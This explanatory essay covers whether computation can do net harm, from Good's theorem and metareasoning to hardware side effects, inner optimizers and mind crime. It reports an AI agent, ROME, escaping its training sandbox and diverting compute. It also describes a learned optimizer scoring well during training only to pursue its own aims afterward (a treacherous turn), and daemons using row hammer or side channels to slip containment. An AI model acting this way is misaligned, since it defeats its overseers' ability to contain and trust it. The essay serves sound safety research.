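# Hazards created by running a search, and whether extra computation can do net harm

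## Why free information, and free thinking, is supposed never to hurt

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, firm or program) should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. In the standard theory, the agent lists the acts open to it and the states the world might be in, and gives each outcome a number, called a utility, for how good it would be. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each state is. A bet that gives a utility of 12 with probability 0.4, and otherwise 0, has an expected utility of 4.8, so the agent should choose a certain utility of 5 over the bet.

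A search is any computation that generates candidates, such as plans, programs or hypotheses, scores them, and returns one that scores well. A chess program searches possible lines of play for a good move, and a route planner does much the same with roads. Real agents are bounded, meaning that they have limited time and memory and cannot work out all the consequences of what they know, so they must also decide how long to search. In the usual theory, thinking uses up time and energy but leads to better decisions, so more thinking cannot hurt if the time and energy are free.

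Some writers on decision theory and AI safety doubt that free thinking never hurts. A search through possible programs might turn up one that pursues its own aims, and a reasoner that models a hostile agent in enough detail might give that agent power over the reasoner. In such cases the computation does more than inform. Whether these effects can make extra computation do net harm, and for whom, depends on the usual argument's assumptions. That argument was originally that free information never hurts, and it may or may not extend to free computation.

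### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note proving that an agent who maximizes expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by accepting free information before a decision. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that information is free only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunity. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces a version of the idea to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

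The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an inquiry has several possible results, and the agent gives result k the probability p(k). Write V(a, k) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned k. An agent that chooses now must settle on one act for all the results, so the best it can expect is

max over a of [ Σ p(k) · V(a, k) ].

An agent that waits can fit the act to the result, and expects

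Σ p(k) · [ max over a of V(a, k) ].

Let a* be the act the agent would choose now. After each result a* is still available, so the best act at that point has at least as high an expected utility as a*. This remains true when averaged over the results, so the expected utility of choosing after seeing the result is never lower than that of choosing now. It is strictly higher if some result that might occur would make another act better than a*.

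Ahmed and Salow offer an analogy with taxes. A government could impose one tax regime on the whole United States, or pick for each State the regime that leaves the most income there. The tailored scheme does at least as well as the uniform one in every State, and since every citizen lives in exactly one State, it does at least as well overall.

In the opening example, the safe act pays 5, and the risky act pays 12 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. An agent that chooses now should take the safe 5. If it can first learn the state, it will take the risky act when the state is good and the safe one when it is bad, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8, a gain of 2.8. A test that is right 80 percent of the time in either state also helps. A favourable result raises the probability of the good state from 0.4 to about 0.73, enough to make the risky act worth taking, and after an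 unfavourable result the agent takes the safe act. The expected payoff is then 6.64. With probability 0.12 the test will mislead the agent into taking the risky act and getting nothing when it could have had 5. Good's claim allows for this, because it is about what the agent should expect before it looks.

### Where the premises give way

The proof is valid, so a counterexample has to break one of its premises. One premise is that the inquiry changes only the agent's beliefs, leaving the available acts, the state of the world and the payoffs as they were. Skyrms takes his counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up before he needs it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adapts another case from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele. A reader who would enjoy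 a crime novel more than a biography can look up the villain before choosing. If she does, she spoils the novel and then prefers the biography, which she enjoys less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel.

Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and learning as revising those probabilities in light of evidence. Their stock reply to such cases, in the version Wheeler gives in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, is that the information was never free, because learning it had a hidden downside. That seems right about the match, and probably about the novel. But the reply narrows the theorem, because "free" now means "without any effect except on what the agent believes". One therefore can't cite the theorem as a reason to think that a particular inquiry has no other effects, and has to check that separately.

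Good also assumed that the agent is certain it will respond to news by conditionalizing, which it now thinks correct, so that its new probability for a claim equals its old probability for the claim given the news. Neth drops this assumption in *Rational Aversion to Information*. Ann is going to bet on the second flip of a coin whose bias she does not know. She can stay out, bet a dollar at even odds, or make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first flip land heads, she ought to think heads two-thirds likely on the second. The even bet on heads is then worth a third of a dollar to her, and the reckless one loses $2 on average. But Ann suspects, with probability ε, that she will overreact, become 90 percent sure of heads and take the reckless bet. (The two bets tie at exactly 90 percent, so she must be slightly surer than that to prefer the reckless one.) Looking at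 the first flip is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 1/7. She should then decline to look, since staying out is worth 0.

Ann can have reason to avoid free information even if she would never actually overreact to it, because she doubts that she will respond correctly. Neth argues that this doubt is reasonable, since whether a brain or a machine will update correctly tomorrow is an empirical question. A fully rational agent can have such a doubt, because expecting to make a mistake is different from making one, and Ann has made none when she chooses. Neth thinks the same reasoning lies behind blind grading, where a teacher avoids learning who wrote a paper for fear of giving that information too much weight.

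Ahmed and Salow challenge a less obvious requirement, that the things one might learn do not overlap. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A viewer who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one step. If it points at 52, she learns that it points at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those are odd, so she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd, and she will lose her money. Likewise, whenever the number is odd, she will buy a ticket on even and lose. Before looking, she thinks odd and even equally likely and would buy neither ticket. Looking therefore costs her 60 cents for certain, and she can work this out beforehand.

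The example works only if inexact perception can give a viewer evidence without her knowing precisely what that evidence is. If she knew she had learned "51, 52 or 53", she could infer that the hand must be at 52, since no other position gives that evidence. Ahmed and Salow hold that she doesn't know this, but philosophers disagree about whether one can have evidence without knowing precisely what it is. The problem also seems less serious for calculation than for eyesight, because there is little doubt about which digit a program has printed. Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle in place of Good's theorem, that an agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, whether or not it ever learns the answer. A gambler who can program a computer to bet one way if a coin is copper and another way if it is not loses nothing from this ability, since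 she can always program the same bet for both.

The remaining premise is that the state does not depend on what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would also take a transparent box holding $1,000. Suppose she also offers a free peek into the opaque box, and predicts just as well for people who peek. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good an outcome each one is evidence for. Skyrms points out that an agent following it will refuse to peek, because it would take both boxes whatever it saw, which makes peeking evidence that the million is missing.

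Skyrms argues that the theorem holds in causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, but Schwarz disagrees. In one of his cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a subject would take if she had no evidence favouring either, then puts $1 in that box and nothing in the other. A bystander who saw this hands the subject a note naming the full box, and she thinks the note is 90 percent likely to be right. If she reads it, she will follow it and expect 90 cents. If she doesn't, she will take the box she was already going to take and expect the whole dollar. Good's formula undervalues choosing without reading the note. She cannot tell which box she will take, so each box considered separately seems to have an even chance of holding the dollar. The formula therefore gives 50 cents, although she rightly expects a dollar from the choice as a whole. Free information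 can also hurt a player in some games because her opponents know what she knows.

All these cases are compatible with expected utility theory. Ahmed and Salow show that the theorem also fails for agents who dislike risk in ways that expected utility theory forbids, and Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague to be represented by a single probability. Some decision theorists count this against the rival theories. That objection is weak, because Neth's example shows that an ordinary maximizer of expected utility can also have reason to refuse free information.

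### From looking to calculating

Unlike an observation, a calculation brings in nothing from outside. Anyone who knows the rules of chess and the position on the board already has, in principle, enough to settle whether White can force a win, and the definition of pi fixes every one of its digits. Still, nobody knows a sufficiently distant digit until somebody computes it, and until then a sensible person would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one tenth. Uncertainty of this kind, about what follows from facts one already has, is called logical uncertainty.

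In the standard theory, an ideal agent has nothing to learn from thinking, because the axioms of probability assign probability 1 to every logical truth. But Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that choosing an act takes computation and computation takes time, and conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. Good also saw that this theory leaves out thinking. He used "dynamic probability" for probability that can change through thought alone, and "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility with the costs of deliberation included.

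The earlier example also applies to computation if the risky act pays 12 when some distant digit of pi is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The agent assigns this a probability of 0.4, so if it chooses now, it takes the safe 5. If it first runs a program that computes the digit, its expected payoff is 7.8. The gain is 2.8, as before, even though running the program involves no observation.

Skyrms shows that the theorem carries over in general if one condition holds, which he labels M. Today's probability for a claim, given that tomorrow's probability for it will be x, must itself be x. This means the agent regards the coming change of mind as learning. It follows that today's probability is the average of the probabilities the agent might hold tomorrow. In the example, a graph of the value of the best available act against the probability that the risky act will pay is flat at 5 until the probability reaches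 5/12, where the risky act overtakes the safe one, and then rises in a straight line to 12. This curve is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. Thinking spreads the agent's probability out from 0.4 to other values that average 0.4, so the average height of the curve at those values is at least its height at 0.4. If the calculation settles the matter completely, the probability moves to 0 or 1, and the average is the height at 0.4 of the straight line joining the ends of the curve, which is 7.8.

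The argument holds whatever causes the change of belief, so it applies to working out a proof on paper as well as to looking through a telescope. But it depends on condition M, which implies that the outcome of a useful calculation must be uncertain beforehand. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." M also rules out thinking that the agent has reason to distrust. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, so he arranged not to hear it and not to be able to act on it if he did. A reasoner that suspects a line of thought will persuade it of something false is in the same position. A bounded agent cannot see everything that follows from its own beliefs, so it can hardly be sure that they satisfy M.

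The theorem also does not justify always taking one more free step of thought before acting. An agent with an endless supply of free information would never act if it always took the next piece first. Skyrms concludes that one has to judge a strategy of deliberation as a whole, including the chance that it ends in no decision. In his example, a demon has predicted which of two boxes, A or B, an agent will choose, and has hidden money under the other. An agent inclined towards B reasons that the money must be under A, leans towards A, then reasons that it must be under B, and so on. If failing to choose pays nothing, the agent would have done better to pick a box at the start.

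### What a computation is worth

In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned these ideas into a rule for when a program should stop thinking. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarizes their definition. Let α be the act that currently looks best, and let α(S) be the act the agent would choose after carrying out a computation S. The value of the computation is

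V(S) = [ U(α(S)) − U(α) ] − TC(|S|),

where U is the utility of an act and TC(|S|) is the cost of the time that S takes. The agent does not know the bracketed term until it has run S, so it works with the expectation. In words, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision, less the cost of time. A computation that cannot change the choice has no benefit at all, however interesting its result.

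For a computation that revises the estimate of some alternative to the current best act, Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected benefit as

∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, taken over all x above α,

where α now stands for the value of the current best act and p(x) is the probability density of the alternative's new estimate. Only estimates that would overtake the current favourite count. In the running example the favourite is worth 5 and the risky act's estimate will move to 12 with probability 0.4, so the benefit is 0.4 × (12 − 5), the same 2.8. If each second of computing costs 0.1, the calculation is worth running so long as it takes less than 28 seconds.

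The resulting procedure is to carry out whichever computation has the highest expected net value, repeat until no computation has a positive expected net value, and then act. Russell tested a version of it in the board game Othello against a standard search that looked six moves ahead. It won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million.

A program that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon, because a computation that changes nothing by itself may enable a later one that does. The definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore counts the improvement from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information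 divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information is worth 2.8 and each computation costs 0.1, the average is at most 28 computations, though a single run may take more.

The equations in all this work explicitly assume that computing lowers utility by some amount and has no other effect on the world. In Liu's summary, the utility of a state depends only on the part of the world outside the agent, and computations are internal steps. The utility lost to a computation depends on how long it lasted, not on which act follows it. Hay and colleagues subtract a fixed amount for every computation, whose only other effect is to give the agent one more result to use. They contrast this with the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines, where every trial is a real pull of a lever. In deliberation the trials are simulations, and the utility lost to a simulation usually doesn't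 depend on how good or bad the simulated act would be. A Go program takes the same fraction of a second to simulate a ruinous move as a brilliant one, and neither simulation changes the actual board.

Russell and Subramanian's model of an agent in its environment assumes without qualification that thinking does not itself affect the environment. The environment's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's external action, not on the internal state of the agent's program. An agent that is still thinking performs a null action, so the environment changes exactly as it would have if the agent had been idle for the same time.

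## What counts as a side effect of computation

Russell and Subramanian's assumption that thinking does not affect the environment is only approximately true. A running program warms its chip, moves charge in and out of memory cells and gives off faint radio waves, and other people may know or guess that it is running. Usually none of this matters. When it does, the computation has a side effect, which is any consequence of running it, or of being disposed to run it, other than the time and energy used and the accurate information gained. Some side effects are good, but only bad ones could make computation do net harm if it took no time or energy.

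### Costs and mistakes

Russell and Wefald's rule already subtracts the time and energy a computation uses, so these don't count as side effects. Two programs that keep the same chip busy for a minute use about the same amount of energy, but their side effects can be quite different because they depend on what each program does. A faster chip shortens a calculation but doesn't necessarily reduce its side effects, and can make them worse.

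Errors count as side effects only if a process has selected them for their effect on the user. The agent in the earlier example gains from a test that is wrong one time in five, because the errors are unrelated to what is at stake when they occur. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski points out that rare prediction errors can be catastrophic for planning if an adversary selects them, even if the predictor is very accurate on average. Suppose a program gives a false storm forecast on one day in a hundred, and a captain sails three times a year. If the errors fall at random, he will sail on a false forecast about once in 33 years. If something in the program makes them fall on his sailing days, he will sail on a false forecast every time, even though the program is still right on 99 days in 100.

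Overthinking can also lower accuracy without any such process. Someone who fits an increasingly complex curve to ten noisy measurements may end up with one that passes through all ten but predicts the eleventh worse than a straight line would. Computation can do harm this way even when it uses no resources, and it violates Skyrms's condition M if the thinker trusts the later answer more. But the harm is only to the belief, and a thinker who knows about the problem can stop sooner or give the later answer less weight. A side effect is something beyond the information gained, so overthinking and honest error, which reduce that information, perhaps below zero, do not count as side effects.

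### When the harm occurs

It helps to sort harmful side effects by when the harm occurs, because that determines what would prevent it.

| Kind of harm | When it occurs | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From running | When the computation runs, even if nobody reads the result | A program's memory accesses corrupt another program's data | Not running it, or isolating it |
| From use | Only if somebody uses the result | A search returns a sabotaged plan | Discarding the result |
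| From learning | As soon as the agent learns the result | A reader works out the ending of a novel | Not learning the result |
| From disposition | When others respond to the agent's ability or readiness to compute, even if it never does | Robbers threaten a clerk who could work out the combination of a safe | Changing the disposition, or what others believe about it |

Kosoy gives a more exotic example of harm from learning in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on AI alignment. She proposes a field called metacosmology, which would study what kinds of intelligent beings might arise in universes with other simple laws, and so who might be simulating ours. Threats from such beings can sway only people who have considered what the beings might want. Kosoy warns that this knowledge could be an infohazard (information that is harmful to have), and that people would need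 to commit beforehand not to give in to blackmail from possible simulators.

Harm from disposition differs from the other kinds because declining to run the computation on a given occasion doesn't prevent it. If the robbers know that the clerk can derive the combination from figures in her ledger, they have a reason to threaten her even if she has never worked it out. Resolving not to work it out protects her only if they know of her resolve. The predictor in Newcomb's problem likewise responds to how the agent is disposed to choose. A rule for deciding, at each moment, whether the next computation is worth running will not account for such harms, since the agent has already incurred them by the time it applies the rule.

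A search that returns a sabotaged plan is harder to classify than the table suggests. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, gives an example in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*. An agent wants to design a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reason to supply a rocket that reaches Neptune, but the design may also include features that serve their values more than the agent's.

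The sabotage is harm from use, because it does nothing if the agent throws the design away. But the same search could do other kinds of harm. The simulated aliens might suffer, whether or not the agent reads their design. They might also send an argument that misleads the agent as soon as the agent reads it. An outsider who knew that the agent takes designs from simulated aliens might exploit that habit. The classification therefore applies to each harm rather than to the computation as a whole.

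The boundary between running a search and using its result also depends on how the search scores its candidates. If a search scores rocket designs by reasoning about them, no rocket is launched until someone builds the design it returns. But a search that builds and launches each design to score it has already used every candidate by the time it returns the best one, and discarding that design doesn't undo the effects of the launches. Much of the physical evidence about side effects comes from searches that tested their candidates on real equipment.

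### Circuits evolved on real hardware

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Many people thought the task was impossible. Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, breeds new ones from the better scorers with random changes, and repeats. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10 corner of a reprogrammable chip. To score a candidate, Thompson's equipment loaded it onto the chip and played it ten half-second bursts of tone. The circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip, and each of its cells responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times shorter than the period of the waves.

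After 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit switched cleanly between 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. To find out how it worked, Thompson held cells at constant values. He kept each change that didn't affect performance, until he could hold no more cells constant. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, but holding that cell constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a diagram of the chip's logic.

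The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had been exposed to during the search. It began to make mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7 percent lower, but 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

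*The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal from ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Oscillation hardly ever arises by chance in such a network, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have picked up radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial, and amplified them. Those signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

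Other circuits in the same line of work depended on equipment around them. Some worked only while the oscilloscope Layzell used to observe them was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

These experiments did no harm, and the surroundings influenced the circuit rather than the reverse. They show that a search scored on physical behaviour can use mechanisms its designers did not have in mind. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search could not have found the radio, because the experimenter must choose in advance which influences to simulate. That is right about the simulated world, but the simulation runs on a physical computer, whose parts can also affect one another in unintended ways.

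### Memory that changes when a program reads its neighbour

Most computers keep their working data in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit in a cell, as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine refreshes every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds. To read a cell, it has to open the cell's whole row by raising the voltage on a wire. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that repeatedly opening and closing one row makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster and lose their data before the next refresh. This effect is called row hammer. It showed up in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including all those made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 openings were enough to cause an error, which takes only 7 milliseconds at about 50 nanoseconds each.

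Kim and colleagues also ran two short programs on ordinary computers. One read alternately from two addresses in different rows, clearing the processor's cache each time so that every read would reach the memory. It needed no special privileges and wrote nothing to memory, yet on one Intel machine it turned more than 11,000 zeros into ones. The other program read from a single address, which left the row open instead of opening and closing it, and changed no bits. The two programs are nearly identical and use about as much computation, but only the first corrupts data that it never accesses. Faster access caused more errors. An AMD machine that accessed memory at about half the rate turned only 47 zeros into ones.

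Memory makers have not eliminated row hammer. *JENGA* (2026) explains that memory cells become more susceptible as they shrink because they hold less charge. *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (2026) describes a related effect, RowPress, in which keeping a row open for a long time flips bits with far fewer openings than row hammer needs. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated row hammer on an NVIDIA graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and used it to cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 percent. According to *GPUThor* (2026), the four earlier attacks on graphics processors flipped only tens of bits per memory bank, so error-correcting memory was enough to defend against them. *GPUThor* examines attacks on processors that have this protection.

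In all these experiments people worked out the access pattern and caused the errors on purpose. An ordinary program seldom hammers a row by accident, because the cache handles most repeated reads before they reach the memory. The worry in AI safety is that a search might find such a pattern because it raises the search's score. Demski's list of problems that still need formal study includes models that develop row-hammer attacks during training to increase their supposed score.

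Thompson's experiment makes it more plausible that a search could find a memory-hammering pattern, since his blind search found and used a physical coupling that nobody had designed. But his search could improve in small steps. It had failed when he scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. A hammering pattern has no effect until a program has repeated it many thousands of times, and the bits it then flips may have nothing to do with the score, so a blind search gets very little guidance towards one. A process with knowledge of computer memory could produce the pattern directly, so the risk depends a good deal on whether the search contains such a process.

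### Programs that copy themselves

A search through programs can also damage its own memory. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a simulated memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programming language had only ten instructions, some of which let a program overwrite itself or its neighbour. In each round, the simulation joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program for a limited time, and split it again. Although nothing scored the programs or selected among them, programs that copied themselves took over the memory within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs.

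The researchers concluded that the replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. Replicators appeared about as often without random mutations as with them. Lucky initial bytes also explained little, since only three runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 rounds. But no replicators emerged in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long.

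*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, revises this explanation. It uses a detector that tests directly whether a program copies itself, instead of waiting for a takeover. When programs interacted, the first replicator appeared after 5 million tests on average, compared with 29 million when programs were drawn uniformly at random. Drawing about half the bytes from the language's instructions reduced the random-sampling figure to 450,000, and one further adjustment reduced it to 94,000. Tuned random sampling therefore finds replicators faster than interaction does, and interaction matters because it lets them spread.

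Replicators are not especially rare in some languages. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had already found them by random search among Lisp programs. A search that runs hundreds of millions of short programs may well run some replicators. If the programs can write to each other's memory, one replicator can wipe out the other candidates, including any good ones, without having any aims. Giving each program its own protected memory prevents this. In these experiments the replicators did no harm, because they overwrote only random code.

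### Inside and outside the channels

A search could contain an inner optimizer, a process that itself optimizes for something. Older texts call this a daemon, and Demski reports that Kosoy distinguishes two types. A Cartesian daemon obeys the whole system's intended input and output protocol. It receives only the data the designers meant it to receive, and it affects the world only through the answers it returns, such as a sabotaged rocket design. A non-Cartesian daemon violates the protocol, for example by flipping bits in another program's memory. "Cartesian" alludes to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances.

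Inspecting or discarding answers can stop a Cartesian daemon, which can act only through its answers, but not a non-Cartesian one, which can do harm while it runs. Containing a non-Cartesian daemon requires isolation, but computers leak signals as they run. Research quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Side Channels Are Common* found that the built-in microphones of ordinary PCs pick up electromagnetic leakage from ongoing computation, and that this leakage often survives in the audio of an internet call.

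*Side-channels* argues that developers could still keep a computation from learning anything in particular about the outside world. They could give it only inputs that would be just as likely in a very different universe, and run it on error-correcting memory without a clock, network access or randomness. Some physical effects could still get out, but a daemon that knows nothing about its surroundings would have trouble aiming them at anything. It could still do damage by accident. The post expresses doubt that either precaution happens by default.

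An agent might also fail to defend its hardware because it doesn't care about the physical world. Taylor considers an agent whose goals concern only an idealized computer, such as getting a certain abstract program to produce a high number. Suppose it runs on a chip vulnerable to row hammer. In the idealized computer, memory never changes unless a program writes to it, so a physical memory error makes no difference to anything the agent values. The agent would therefore have no reason to use resources defending against subprocesses that exploit the chip. It would still protect itself from subprocesses that exploit weaknesses in its approximations, since those weaknesses also exist in the idealized computer.

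Taylor points out a gap in this argument. Efficient reasoning about mathematics usually has an empirical part, in which the reasoner checks which methods have given right answers so far, and such a reasoner might notice that its hardware was producing errors. It is less clear whether it would do anything about them. An agent that uses Russell and Subramanian's model has a similar blind spot, but its mistake is about facts and evidence could correct it, whereas the agent in Taylor's example could know all the facts about row hammer and still see no reason to act.

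*Let It Flow* (2025), by the developers of an open-source AI agent called ROME, describes a training process that had effects outside its intended bounds, though by a more ordinary route than row hammer. ROME writes and runs code, and the developers were training it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Security alerts showed that their training servers were generating prohibited network activity. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training logs, they found that the activity coincided with episodes in which the agent was using its tools. The agent had reached beyond its intended sandbox and diverted some computing capacity to other purposes, although the task instructions did not request this and completing the tasks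 did not require it.

These harms occurred during the search, before anybody used the finished model, and the first warning came from the firewall, not from the training data. The agent had tools that could act on real machines, and the barrier around those tools failed, so the harms did not come from computation alone. The developers' own account gives no figures for how often this happened. They reasonably call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, but their evidence does not establish that the agent had aims of its own.

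### Minds inside a search

A search could also do harm without any effect outside the computer, if it is detailed enough to contain beings that suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this mind crime. An agent that wants to know how somebody would respond to bad news might simulate that person hearing it, perhaps thousands of times with different wording. If the simulated people have experiences, their distress is real whether or not the agent looks at the output, and deleting them afterwards might also be wrong. An agent that simulated a whole civilization to get a rocket design could do far more harm.

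Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested looking for a nonperson predicate, a test that an agent could apply to a computation before running it. The test may wrongly reject many harmless programs, but it must never pass one that contains a person. No one knows how to write a test that meets this requirement and still lets an agent do much useful modelling.

*Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) has a more limited aim, which is to define when one computation is informative about another. It considers a predictor that assigns probabilities to the results of computations it has not run. One computation is informative about another if learning its result changes the predictor's probabilities for the other. For example, let X and Y be two unrelated, difficult calculations that each give 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 when exactly one of them gives 1. In ordinary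 probability theory, learning Y does not change the probabilities for Z if X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a bounded predictor that has learned Y can put all its effort into X, and might go from 50 to 80 percent confidence in the right value of Z. An overseer could use this measure to veto any computation that is informative about a detailed simulation of a reference human.

TsviBT thinks the scheme fails in general. To judge whether a computation contains a mind, the overseer may have to think about it in so much detail that the overseer commits mind crime itself. If the predictor is powerful enough to work out everything about the reference human, it will learn nothing new from any computation, and the overseer will veto nothing. The scheme also works from a blacklist, rejecting computations that clearly resemble one human, but the agent needs assurance that a computation contains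 no minds at all, including minds that are nothing like ours.

Simulated minds may not count as side effects. John Searle argued that simulating a mind need not produce one, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nobody wet. On views like his, consciousness depends on a system's physical material or organization, and a program on an ordinary chip lacks it however well it imitates a person. Functionalists hold that any system that does the right processing has a mind, whatever it is made of. The dispute is unresolved. Even if functionalism is true, many useful predictions don't require simulating a person. A person can predict that bad news will upset a friend without creating an upset copy of the friend.

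These doubts reduce the expected harm, but they don't make it negligible, because a search can run an enormous number of simulations. Suppose an agent assigns probability q to the claim that its simulations contain beings that suffer. If it runs n simulations, and each would involve harm h if the claim is true, the expected harm is q × n × h. With q at one in a thousand and h at 0.01, a single simulation has an expected harm of 0.00001, which is tiny compared with the 2.8 that the calculation was worth in the running example. A million simulations have an expected harm of 10, so the search does net harm in expectation if the utilities include the suffering. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would still value the search at 2.8 and run it, despite the expected harm to the simulated beings.

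## How a search can produce an optimizer with aims of its own

An agent that simulates aliens to get a rocket design knows that it is consulting somebody, but a search can also produce a process with aims of its own without anyone intending it. The usual example is machine learning. Programmers choose how to score a neural network, then run a training algorithm that adjusts the network's millions of numerical settings until it scores well. They often can't tell how the finished network does its task, and it might do so by running a search of its own.

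### What counts as an inner optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. They call an optimizer found by another optimizer a "mesa-optimizer", or inner optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer ran a search and the cap itself doesn't. They consider image classifiers similar, because training has optimized them to make few errors but they generally don't optimize anything themselves. If a trained network does work by searching, the inner optimizer is the network as a whole, not a smaller agent inside it.

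The training algorithm selects networks by their score, but a network that searches will choose its outputs by its own objective, which can differ from the score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the furniture. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the score on the training data but not elsewhere. They also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children, though they warn that the analogy doesn't hold up if examined closely.

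Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat this as one case of a wider problem, that the parts of a system can pursue conflicting goals. An agent that builds houses might hand the stairs to a subsystem that cares only about stairs. A designer who specifies that subsystem can try to tie its goal to the whole house. But a problem solver eventually doesn't know how to divide the problem further, and has to try things and keep what scores well. Nobody has then specified the subsystem's goal. Demski and Garrabrant expect that goal to be a shortcut, since an inner optimizer that repeated the outer search exactly would save no work. For example, a search for a good pizza maker might find one that aims at kneading dough and chopping ingredients.

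### Running, selecting and acting

An inner optimizer can do harm when the search runs a candidate that contains one, when it selects that candidate, or when somebody acts on the candidate's output. These events can have very different probabilities. Thompson's search for a tone-detecting circuit ran about 250,000 tests to return one circuit. Suppose that a search through programs runs a million candidates, and that one in 10,000 contains a malign optimizer. The search will run about 100 malign programs, even if they all score badly. Running them can do harm if they can corrupt memory or contain beings that suffer. If they can only produce output, they do harm only if one of them outscores every other candidate and the user then does what it recommends.

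Most neural networks come from a different kind of search, in which the training algorithm keeps a single network and adjusts it many thousands of times. It runs each version briefly and selects the last. An inner optimizer that appears halfway through will run for the rest of training unless later adjustments remove it.

### Demski's argument

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski gives a short argument that a search may return a malign optimizer:

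1. A rich space of candidates contains malign inner optimizers, even if they are a small fraction of it.
2. A powerful search returns only candidates that score very well, which are also a very small fraction of the space.
3. Some malign inner optimizers score very well.
4. So there is some chance that the search returns one.

The first premise is hard to deny if the space consists of all programs up to some generous length, but it fails for narrow spaces, such as the straight lines that could be fitted to a set of measurements. The second premise describes what makes a search powerful. The argument depends most on the third. An optimizer may score well because its aim happens to match the score during training, as in the maze with red doors. It might also model the training process and produce good outputs so that training keeps it, then pursue its own aim once training has ended and its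 behavior can no longer lower its score. Bostrom calls such a reversal a treacherous turn.

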